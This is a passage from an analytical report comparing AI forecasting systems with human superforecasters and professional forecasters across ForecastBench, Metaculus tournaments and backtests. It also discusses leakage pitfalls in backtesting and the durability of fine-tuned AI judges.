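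By November, the claim had begun to appear with fewer qualifications. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the institute, states that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions", and gives ForecastBench as an example. It describes transfer to other kinds of question as the open problem, starting with conditional questions (if this party wins, how likely is a stock market crash?). When the institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

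The first ForecastBench round showed a similar gap. Half of the 1,000 questions for AI systems were "combination questions", which asked for the probability that two events would both happen, that only one would, and so on. The superforecasters didn't answer these, so Karger and colleagues multiplied the superforecasters' forecasts for the separate events as if the events were unrelated, which should understate how well they would have done. With combination questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best AI model 0.130, a gap about twice as large as on single questions. The current 500-question format leaves out combination questions.

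## Metaculus tournaments: bots and professionals on fresh questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series, FutureEval, in which AI systems and professional human forecasters predict the same events at about the same time, so nobody has to extrapolate the human scores. Metaculus published the spring 2026 results in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). A team of ten professionals finished slightly ahead of a team of ten leading bots, by a margin that chance could easily produce.

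### The spring 2026 tournament

A bot here is an automated forecasting system, usually one or more language models plus software that searches for news. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Outside developers entered 111 of the bots and competed for $50,000, and Metaculus ran the rest. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. All the questions resolved by the end of May. Just over half were yes-or-no and the rest were numeric or multiple-choice, roughly the same mix as on the main Metaculus site.

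The ten professionals, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the 297 questions. Metaculus drew the 99 at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, apart from some scheduling constraints. The margins of error therefore apply to a real population, the questions Metaculus gave its bots that season.

The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of those three days, so they could read slightly more recent news. Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts hidden, so the bots couldn't copy them.

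### The head-to-head score

Metaculus combines each team's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right)$$

Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

Suppose the Pros give an event 80% and the bots give it 60%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.80), or about −28.8. If it doesn't, the score uses the probabilities of "no", which are 40% for the bots and 20% for the Pros, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40/0.20), or about +69.3. A team loses more points for being confidently wrong than it gains for being confidently right, so one confident mistake can cancel several small gains.

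In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the average was only −1.25. If each question were a fair coin toss between the two teams, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. So there is decent evidence that the Pros were closer to the truth more often, but no good evidence that they were better on average. The average matters more to a user who is worried about large errors.

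### Picking the bot team on other questions

With 173 bots competing, some will do well by luck. If Metaculus had picked the ten best bots on the 99 shared questions and then compared them with the Pros on the same questions, it would have counted that luck as skill.

Judging by the intervals Metaculus reports for the leading bots, a single bot's average over 99 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. As a rough estimate, if all 173 bots were equally good, the ten highest scorers would still average about 8 points (two standard errors) above their true level. Real bots differ in skill, so the actual inflation would be smaller, and taking the median of ten forecasts would also change it. But the Pros led by 1.25 points, so a sixth of that 8-point inflation would have been enough to put the bots ahead.

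Metaculus therefore set aside every question the Pros would answer, ranked the bots by their total score on the rest (198 of which it could score), and took the top ten. Any luck that helped a bot make the team doesn't carry over to the shared questions, so the team's score on them is a fair estimate of its skill. This also treats the two sides alike, since the Pros earned their places in earlier tournaments.

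Six of the ten bots chosen this way were also among the ten best bots on the shared questions. Ten bots picked at random from the 173 would, on average, include fewer than one of those ten. Bots' accuracy therefore carried over from one random part of a season to another, although some of the overlap comes from ranking by total score, which rewards bots that answer nearly every question in both parts.

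The highest estimate came from a team of four bots. Results were similar for teams of two to ten, and larger teams did worse. The finding that the bots nearly matched the Pros therefore describes a few carefully chosen bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 entrants in the summer 2026 tournament scored −12.08.

### Better bots or different questions?

Metaculus has run the comparison in the same basic form since 2024. Up to spring 2026, the bot team's average scores against the Pros were:

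| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the Pros gave 80% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 79%.

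Scores appear to decline slowly across the first four rows, even though language models improved a lot over that year. But the intervals are wide enough that a constant true score of −15 would fit all four seasons, and Metaculus saw "no clear trend" at the time. Some of the apparent decline is probably due to new question formats. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the Q1 2025 tournament, note that the earlier ones had only yes-or-no questions. Q1 2025 added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and the bots did worst on multiple choice.

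The jump to spring 2026 is about 18.8 points. Combining the two seasons' errors gives an interval of roughly 10 to 28, so the jump is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of questions. If both sets of questions came from the same pool, the bots improved relative to the Pros.

They may not have come from the same pool, and the mix of question types is one thing that can be checked. The bot team's scores by type were:

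| | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Shared questions, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 3.47 | 21 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |

(The Pros answered 27 numeric questions. The 21 are the continuous ones, where the answer can take any value in a range.)

The bots gained on every question type. Applying the Q2 2025 scores to the spring 2026 mix of types gives about −18.7 instead of −20.0, so the change in mix accounts for little more than one point of the gain. The questions may also have changed within each type, for instance towards topics where a quick search could answer them.

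Metaculus's own bots provide another useful check, because they run on a standard prompt that has barely changed since 2024, and Metaculus swaps only the model. The bot using OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in Q2 2025. In spring 2026, an o3 bot finished outside the top 20 of 173. Different questions could have pushed it down a few places, but a fall that large suggests that the competing bots improved. Comparing o3 with the Pros in both seasons would be the best way to separate these explanations. If o3 trailed the Pros by the same distance each time, the questions were about equally favourable to bots, and the newer systems were better. Metaculus shares its code and data, so an outside researcher could probably make this comparison.

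Most of the gain looks like real improvement in the best available bots, though not necessarily a 19-point improvement in any particular bot. The team had newer models and better software around them, and it was chosen from a larger field.

Wilson reports a bot team score of −0.26 for summer 2026 (p = 0.935), which is not clearly different from the spring score (p = 0.784). These figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way for summer. Pooling the two seasons gives an average of about −1, give or take 3, so a Pro lead as large as the one in 2025 is now very unlikely, though either side could still have a small lead.

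Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie", and advised readers not to give the split by question type much credence. That advice is sound, because none of the three spring results differs clearly from zero if scores within each type vary as much as they do overall. The margins of error would then be about 5 points for yes-or-no questions, 8 for numeric and 14 for multiple choice. If the differences between types were real, the bots would lead on any mix of yes-or-no and numeric questions that was more than about 42% numeric, which is the kind of reversal that systems A and B illustrated earlier. But 21 questions are too few to show whether the differences are real.

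The interface may also explain part of the numeric result. Bots submit probability distributions through software, while people draw theirs by clicking on a screen. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raises the score on a question such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver without requiring any insight about Airbus. Metaculus converts questions to a different format when it discovers this.

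Descriptions of the contest have gone out of date quickly. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was based on single models given a standard prompt, so the bot team's near-parity with the Pros in spring doesn't refute it. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led every competition "by a large margin", which was true of most results published by then but became outdated in September. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which is still true. Because they resolve within about five months, the tournament can't show how bots and Pros compare on events several years away.

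### Is accuracy a stable trait?

The spring tournament also has the best evidence so far for the trait view. When Metaculus ranked everybody individually on the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Metaculus had chosen the Pros beforehand for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly, and that record held up on questions nobody had seen. The comparison even favored the best bot, because it was picked out afterwards as the top scorer of 173 on these same questions, so luck had helped its score in a way it had not helped the Pros'.

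Other evidence also suggests that forecasting skill varies a lot between people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. A gap that wide would probably persist on different questions. Aggregate forecasts can also be consistent. The Metaculus community prediction, a median of all forecasters' predictions that gives more weight to recent ones, has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

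But the nine-of-ten result is weaker than it sounds, for several reasons.

The Pros could read one another's forecasts, so the nine successes aren't independent. A good insight from one Pro could improve all ten scores, and the tournament doesn't show how well any of them would have done alone. Their average peer scores, which measure accuracy relative to everyone else on the same question, range from 18.6 to 25.3. That spread is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical individual score, so the results don't show which Pro is best.

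The result also depends on ranking by total score. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the questions but averaged 23.2 on them, higher than six of the Pros. It may have been lucky in which questions it answered, and the interval around its average is wide, from 11.2 to 35.1. Ranking by total is a sensible way to stop a bot from winning on a few lucky forecasts, but totals depend on how many questions a bot answered as well as how accurate it was.

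A more basic problem is that no ordinary human forecasters took part. Ten people picked at random from the site might also have beaten most bots if they had been given three days and a shared discussion. The tournament shows that people with good records did well again, but not how much of their success came from the ability those records measured. To find out, Metaculus would need to test a group of less accomplished forecasters under the same conditions.

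By summer, only four of the ten Pros beat every bot. This may exaggerate the change, since the larger field made a lucky top bot score more likely and the team scores hardly moved. Still, it fits a modest version of the trait view, in which the Pros' skill persists but no longer guarantees that they outscore the best bots.

The individual and team results for spring seem to conflict because they measure different things. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and the ten-bot team scored −1.25. Combining several bots probably removes some of their separate mistakes. The Pros had seen one another's forecasts before anyone took a median, which may have left less for the median to correct.

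### Cassi on two tests

Cassi AI's system ranked just above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's market questions. In the Metaculus individual table for spring 2026, Cassi's bot came 14th, below all ten Pros. Someone who read only the first result would expect a better placing, but the two tests differ in many ways:

- Some of ForecastBench's market questions stay open for years. The Metaculus questions resolved within months, and about a third of the shared ones weren't yes-or-no.
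- The systems may not be the same. Metaculus let developers update their bots during the season, and the Cassi entry on ForecastBench led the board in July and August, months after the spring tournament closed.
- ForecastBench supplies a market price. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots contains none, though a bot with web access might find one for a similar question.
- On ForecastBench, Cassi's rival was the 2024 superforecaster median. On Metaculus, it faced ten individuals answering the same questions in 2026.
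- ForecastBench uses squared error and Metaculus uses logarithms, which punish a confident miss more severely.

The published figures show that missed questions do not explain why Cassi finished behind the lowest-scoring Pro. It answered 97 of the 99 questions, and scoring its usual average on the other two would still have left it behind.

Both of Cassi's results could be due to chance. It averaged 17.4 points, with an interval from 9.7 to 25.2, and nine of the ten Pros had averages inside that range. Its lead on ForecastBench was also well inside the margin of error. A system slightly worse than a typical Pro, and about level with the 2024 superforecasters, could easily have produced both results.

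Cassi's rank also varied within the Metaculus tournament. It was outside the top ten on the bot-only questions, which is why it didn't make the bot team, but it was the fourth-best bot on the shared questions and finished sixth overall. The rules were the same throughout, and any updates during the season would have affected both sets of questions about equally. This suggests that differences in the questions alone can move a bot several places.

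The change in comparison group probably doesn't explain Cassi's lower placing, at least not in the obvious way, because moving from a group median to individuals should have made Cassi look better. It would have made Cassi look worse only if the 2026 Pros were much stronger than the 2024 superforecasters, perhaps because they now have AI tools and can share what they find. Neither test gave both groups the same questions.

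These results don't separate the effect of Cassi's version from the effect of the market price, and either could be large. In spring, Metaculus's bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting, so one setting can change a score by more than the gap between Cassi and the average Pro. ForecastBench's own models also do far better when the prompt includes the price. To separate the two effects, Cassi AI would have to run one fixed version on new questions, with and without the price. The effect of question type would be easier to find, by scoring Cassi's yes-or-no forecasts separately in the Metaculus data.

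### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is open to humans and bots, and hundreds entered. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, also reports that two AI models took the top places.

This result is weaker evidence than FutureEval's near-tie, though it sounds more decisive, because nobody picked the winning system in advance and first place in a large field usually takes some luck. In August, Telling the Future described such placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. Preseen came third in the spring Cup and then missed the top five in summer. The number of AI systems near the top is more informative than which one won, and in August they held five of the top ten places.

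Percentile claims from the Cup need particular care. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists how Metaculus's own bots did in three Cups:

| Cup | Model | Among all entrants | Among those who forecast over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

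In spring 2026 the bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who took part seriously. Most entrants answered too few questions to place well, so beating them required little more than answering more questions.

AI companies also point to trading profits as evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the summer Cup, has made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio there. Trading does test forecasters on new questions against people with money at stake. But journalists heard about the developer's return because it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and their articles don't mention the traders who lost money using similar tools. FutureSearch's return is smaller but easier to follow from here on, because the portfolio's starting value was stated.

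A second AI win would be more informative than the first, particularly if the same system won both times. The fall Cup is scheduled to end on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

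## Forecasting systems tested on past questions, then on new ones

Live tournaments like Metaculus's take months because forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Developers who want results sooner run a backtest, in which they give a system questions whose outcomes are already known and try to limit it to information from before some earlier date. The score carries over to new questions only if that limit held and the old questions resemble the new ones.

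### FiveThirtyNine

The best-known dispute over a backtest concerns FiveThirtyNine, a bot that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released in September 2024 and described as superhuman. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against an event, and estimate a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it on 177 past events from Metaculus. Its accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches the crowd is superhuman too.

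The 0.7-point difference is about one question out of 177. Phan and colleagues gave a margin of 1.4 points either way. If accuracy means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the choice of 177 questions alone would give a 95% margin of about 5 points, so the published margin probably covers only variation between runs of the bot. According to the announcement, the bot did poorly on very recent events, nobody had tested it on financial markets, and "superhuman" didn't mean superhuman in every respect. But the announcement also offered the bot for any question a user typed in.

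The Brier scores told a less flattering story. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bot scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952, so the crowd was ahead. The bot took the lead, at 0.0934, only after its developers applied Platt scaling, a correction that usually pushes cautious forecasts towards 0% or 100%. In its simplest form it multiplies the log odds of each forecast by a constant:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = d\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

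With $d = 1.73$, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%, 95% becomes 99%, and 50% stays put. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* pointed out that nobody had given the crowd's forecasts the same treatment, and suggested that a fair test would. (FutureSearch builds AI forecasters itself, and says that cheap superhuman bots would make much of its work obsolete.)

Danny Halawi, a co-author of the ForecastBench paper, then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Halawi also wrote, in posts that readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, that GPT-4o had information about events after its supposed training cutoff of October 2023. This included Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which one of the Metaculus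 questions asked about.

The re-test was informal, and one reader wanted somebody else to check the method before trusting it. The crowd also did much worse on Halawi's questions than on the original 177, so his were probably harder, and the bot's score would have worsened regardless of its skill. The wider gap between bot and crowd is more difficult to explain. Before rescaling, the bot trailed the crowd by 0.0047 on the original questions, and it trailed by 0.054 on the new ones. Leaving out the rescaling can't plausibly account for that, since rescaling had improved the bot's score by only 0.0065 on the original questions.

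Halawi's test was also a backtest and used the same search code, so any answers leaked through search should have helped the bot there too. The original result was therefore probably due more to GPT-4o's training data, or to the particular mix of 177 questions, than to search leaks alone.

The LessWrong thread contains no reply to Halawi from the bot's developers. Metaculus invited them to enter the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay the running costs. Entering would have been a fairly cheap way to settle the dispute.

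Other papers from 2024 also made strong claims based on little evidence. FutureSearch describes one, by Schoenegger and colleagues, that tested a group of language models on 31 questions. It counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. By that standard, the human crowd, which scored 0.19, was equivalent to someone who answered 50% every time.

### How a backtest can overstate accuracy

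*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains several ways a backtest can make a forecaster look better than it is.

Search results can contain the answer to a past question even when the search is restricted by date, because websites often update a page without changing its publication date. FiveThirtyNine's developers used whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024 as their example question. A LessWrong reader searched for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from 19 April 2024.

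Information about the future can leak into a backtest even when every article predates the cutoff, because today's search engine chooses which articles to show. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A forecaster reading those results would get a hint that nobody had in 2018. Deleting articles that mention later events doesn't remove this hint. It can also bias the test, because the original version of a deleted article may have pointed to the wrong outcome, and the forecaster is never exposed to that misleading evidence.

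The model's training data may also include text from after its published cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, normally responded that it had no information about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. They concede that this might have been a guess, since newspapers were discussing a visit in October. Instructing a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't work well either. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore information they had learned and models that had never learned it.

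Choosing questions because they have already resolved can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this reason. If a system scores a perfect 0 on 10% of its questions because of this flaw and 0.15 on the rest, its average is 0.135. That improvement of 0.015 is three times the gap between FiveThirtyNine and the crowd before rescaling.

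Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset includes the question of whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

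When the answers to a backtest's questions are correlated, ranking forecasters by score rewards gambling. For example, a backtest might have 100 policy questions about 2025, forecast as of September 2024, where every answer is yes if one candidate wins the US presidential election and no if the other does. A forecaster who thinks the race is even says 50% each time and scores 0.25 whoever wins, where 0 is a perfect score. A gambler who assumes one winner scores either 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, which is much worse. But if twenty gamblers enter and ten back each candidate, the ten who guessed the election correctly get perfect scores on all 100 questions and take the top ten places. Picking the best of many overconfident systems has the same effect, though Paleka and colleagues don't claim that language models gamble on purpose.

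The topics may also be unrepresentative. In ForecastBench's original question bank, 468 of the 914 questions from Polymarket were about sport. A good score on those questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast what a finance ministry needs to know.

Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that these faults inflated the published results. Some faults might help every system about equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Others can change the ranking, because systems differ in how much they search and how recent their training data is.

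### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, is a better test of transfer, because its developers tried it on old questions, on harder old questions and on live ones. Ten copies of a language model research each question separately. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them, and Platt scaling stretches the final probability. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report these Brier scores:

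| Question set | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 round | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| Market questions from that round | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Liquid markets, April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | – | 0.1111 |

They conclude from the first row that the system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The abstract goes further and claims "expert-level forecasting at scale".

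The superforecasters answered only 200 questions, so the 498 in the first row must count many dataset questions several times, once for each date on which they resolve. This is weaker evidence than 498 separate questions would provide. Alur and colleagues also pool all 498 forecasts, while ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions equal weight. Their figures imply that the system scored about 0.113 on dataset questions and the superforecasters about 0.118. With equal weights, the system's lead would shrink from 0.0034 to about 0.0015. They also report a lead of 0.0053 on 602 questions, but that comparison must reuse the same superforecasts.

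Some of the 76 market questions have resolution dates as late as 2050. According to Paleka and colleagues, ForecastBench scored unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast, so some of these questions may have been scored against market prices rather than actual results.

As with FiveThirtyNine, the system's lead depended on rescaling its forecasts. A plain average of ten runs scored 0.1140, behind the superforecasters. This time, however, the developers took their multiplier of 1.73 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the test, and they rescaled the superforecasters' forecasts too. The system stayed ahead even with the multiplier that gave the superforecasters their best score.

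Alur and colleagues also audited their search results for leaks. A language model flagged suspicious results, and people checked 502 of them by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information. Replacing the forecast on every heavily flagged question with 50% worsened the Brier score by only 0.0007. But the model missed 9 of the 25 leaks that the human checkers found, and it searched for explicit statements, so it would probably not have caught anything like the Wuhan search. The kind of leak it could catch seems to have had too little effect to explain the result.

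The system beat the market price by 0.021 on ForecastBench but did worse than the price by 0.015 on liquid markets. For the liquid-market test, Alur and colleagues took 322 questions on politics, economics and technology from a large prediction market, leaving out sport, weather and any question with fewer than 5,000 traded contracts. The system forecast each question at five dates.

The AI most likely beat the market on one question set but not the other because the market prices in the second set were harder to beat. Superforecasters beat the ForecastBench prices by about the same margin as the AI did, so those prices were not hard to beat. They came partly from small markets and from sites where nobody bets real money. On liquid markets, traders have a financial incentive to correct obvious mistakes.

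On the liquid markets, combining the system's forecasts with the market price still improved accuracy. An average that gave the price two thirds of the weight and the AI one third scored 0.106, better than either alone. On the ForecastBench market questions, however, mixing in the price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse. A user with access to a liquid price would do best to treat the AI's forecast as a supplement to it.

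In the live test, the developers collected open prediction markets over a week in August 2025 and blocked the system from seeing prices. The system scored slightly better than the market on the 64 that had closed by 26 August, but Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the two. The test ruled out leaks, but selection could still have affected the result because only markets that closed within days counted. No superforecasters took part, so the test can't confirm the system's best-known claim, which compares it with them.

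### BLF

BLF (the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster) is a 2026 system that keeps running notes as it searches: a current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. It revises the notes after each of up to ten steps. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested it on 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds, half of them market questions and half dataset questions, and compared it with three systems near the top of the public board. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the overall scores were:

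| | 26 October 2025 | 9 November 2025 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | – | – |
| Foresight-32B | – | 69.3 | – |
| Market prices and base rates, no AI | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.9 |

BLF's leads over Cassi and Foresight-32B were statistically significant, but its lead over Grok wasn't. BLF was also the only system that clearly beat the method in the last row, which needs no language model.

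But Murphy took the rivals' scores from forecasts they had submitted to the leaderboard in autumn 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes. BLF answered the same questions months later, using a Google model released after both rounds had closed. Murphy filtered the search results and estimates that 1.5% of those BLF used still contained later information. Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as the only strict limit on what information it can contain, and by that standard BLF's model could have contained some of the answers. A newer model might also have beaten the older ones without the running notes.

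BLF led Cassi by 0.9 points in the first round and by 4.1 in the second, two weeks later. On market questions, BLF was no better than the market price in the first round and 5.1 points better in the second, though neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. So the size of BLF's advantage is uncertain even within the backtest. Murphy reports no live result and says the paper "does not establish live forecasting performance".

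Murphy's experiments also show that improvements to a forecaster don't always carry over. Adding the running notes raised the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but did not help GPT-5.4 (−0.4). In preliminary work, Murphy also found that the AIA Forecaster's supervising model, which had improved that system on its own test, did worse than a simple average.

### Topic, date and wording

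Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question. BLF scored 83.8 on market questions and 62.7 on dataset questions (Brier scores of about 0.026 and 0.139). Most of that difference comes from question difficulty, since the version without AI showed a similar drop. Murphy estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in scores.

The ranking of systems can also change with topic. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B, a small model trained on past questions, reached first place for sport on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark. In Murphy's comparison, it had the lowest overall score of the four AI systems and did no better than market prices and base rates. The two comparisons used different rivals and different information, so topic may not fully explain the difference. Even so, choosing the model for economic questions because of its sports ranking would have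 been risky.

How much newer the question is than the model's training data also matters. On ForecastBench's July 2024 questions, search improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114. In the live test of August 2025, search improved it from 0.361 to 0.100. Without search, the system did far worse than someone answering 50% every time, probably because its knowledge was more than a year old. Earlier researchers had found that search made no difference to AI forecasters, which was nearly true for older questions and a clumsy search tool.

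Rewording a question can change the forecast even when the meaning hardly changes. One LessWrong reader asked FiveThirtyNine about essentially the same development in several ways and got probabilities from 10% to 78%. Another asked whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. Those answers can't all be right, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040 and 2050. Readers picked these cases because they looked bad, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But they show that an average over 177 carefully worded Metaculus questions is weak evidence of how the bot handles questions from the public.

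### What backtests are good for

Live tests are slow and often too small to detect modest improvements. Suppose two versions of a system differ by 0.005 in Brier score, and the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question. A test would need about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Collecting that many at the rate of Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament would take more than ten seasons, and both versions would be obsolete by then. A backtest can supply the questions in an afternoon, and the developer can run it again after each change. Alur and colleagues' comparison of search methods and Murphy's test of running notes would both have been hard to do live.

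Live tests can get larger if they use many short questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which adds 20 events a day from prediction markets, gives every model the same articles and prices, and scores the forecasts once the events are over. By October 2025 it had 1,367 resolved events covering 72,136 yes-or-no markets. That is about 53 markets per event, though, and markets on the same event, such as which team will win a championship, are far from independent.

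Backtests are most informative when developers take a few precautions:

- They include a question only if every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test. This rules out the question about the Queen.
- They search a fixed archive saved at the time, and use a model released before the questions opened.
- They repeat the test from several starting dates, so that one election can't decide the ranking.
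- They give the human forecasts the same information and the same rescaling as the AI's.

These precautions have drawbacks. An archive is usually worse than a modern search engine, and if only older models are allowed, nobody can backtest the newest one until new events have happened. Developers therefore tend to rely on stated cutoffs and leak filters. That seems reasonable for choosing between two versions of the same system, since both benefit from roughly the same leaks. It is riskier for comparing a system with humans, who did not have the leaked information.

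There is little evidence on whether backtest rankings predict live rankings. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists several developers who backtested with strict cutoffs and later did well on live questions, including Mantic, whose bots have ranked highly in Metaculus tournaments, and the developers of the AIA Forecaster and Foresight-32B. But it notes that developers who never backtest have stayed competitive, and that Mantic's successful live bots may not have used the model it had backtested. A list of successes also can't show how many systems did well in a backtest and then did poorly on live questions. A proper test would run about twenty unchanged systems on both old and new questions and compare the two rankings, which none of these developers did.

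In a smaller experiment, Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding forecasts close to the Metaculus community's, which also avoids waiting for outcomes. The tuned prompt beat the original by that measure but did worse in the live tournament of autumn 2025, where it averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions and the original averaged 4.71. Metaculus suggests several possible reasons, including out-of-date community forecasts and an unrepresentative set of questions, but hasn't tested them.

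## AI judges applied to newer models and unseen questions

Anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened, but much of the work that AI judges score never gets a definite right answer. Developers use judges to compare models, supply the reward signal in training and filter machine-written training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). They measure a judge's accuracy on questions with known answers and on models available at the time, then apply the judge to newer models and other questions.

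### What a judge does

In the usual set-up, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes, a judge receives a question and two responses, and returns a verdict on which response is better. (Scoring an agent's multi-step work raises problems of its own.)

The order of the responses can affect an AI judge's verdict. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports, for example, that GPT-4o-mini strongly favours whichever response comes second. Researchers therefore often run each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count the judge as correct only if it picks the better response both times. They call the resulting score consistent accuracy.

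A judge that always picks the second response scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but 0% on consistent accuracy. A judge that picks at random each time scores 25% on consistent accuracy, so a score of 55% is 30 points above chance rather than 5.

### The shelf-life study

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) study how long a trained judge stays useful. They treat a judge's input as a draw from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses, so they can change the agents while keeping the questions fixed, or vice versa.

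They used two datasets with known answers: DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Nine open-weight models served as agents. Each answered every question 20 times, and the share of correct answers split them into two groups:

| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B |
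| Correct on DeepScaleR | 17–26% | 42–50% |
| Correct on MMLU-Pro | 34–43% | 56–69% |

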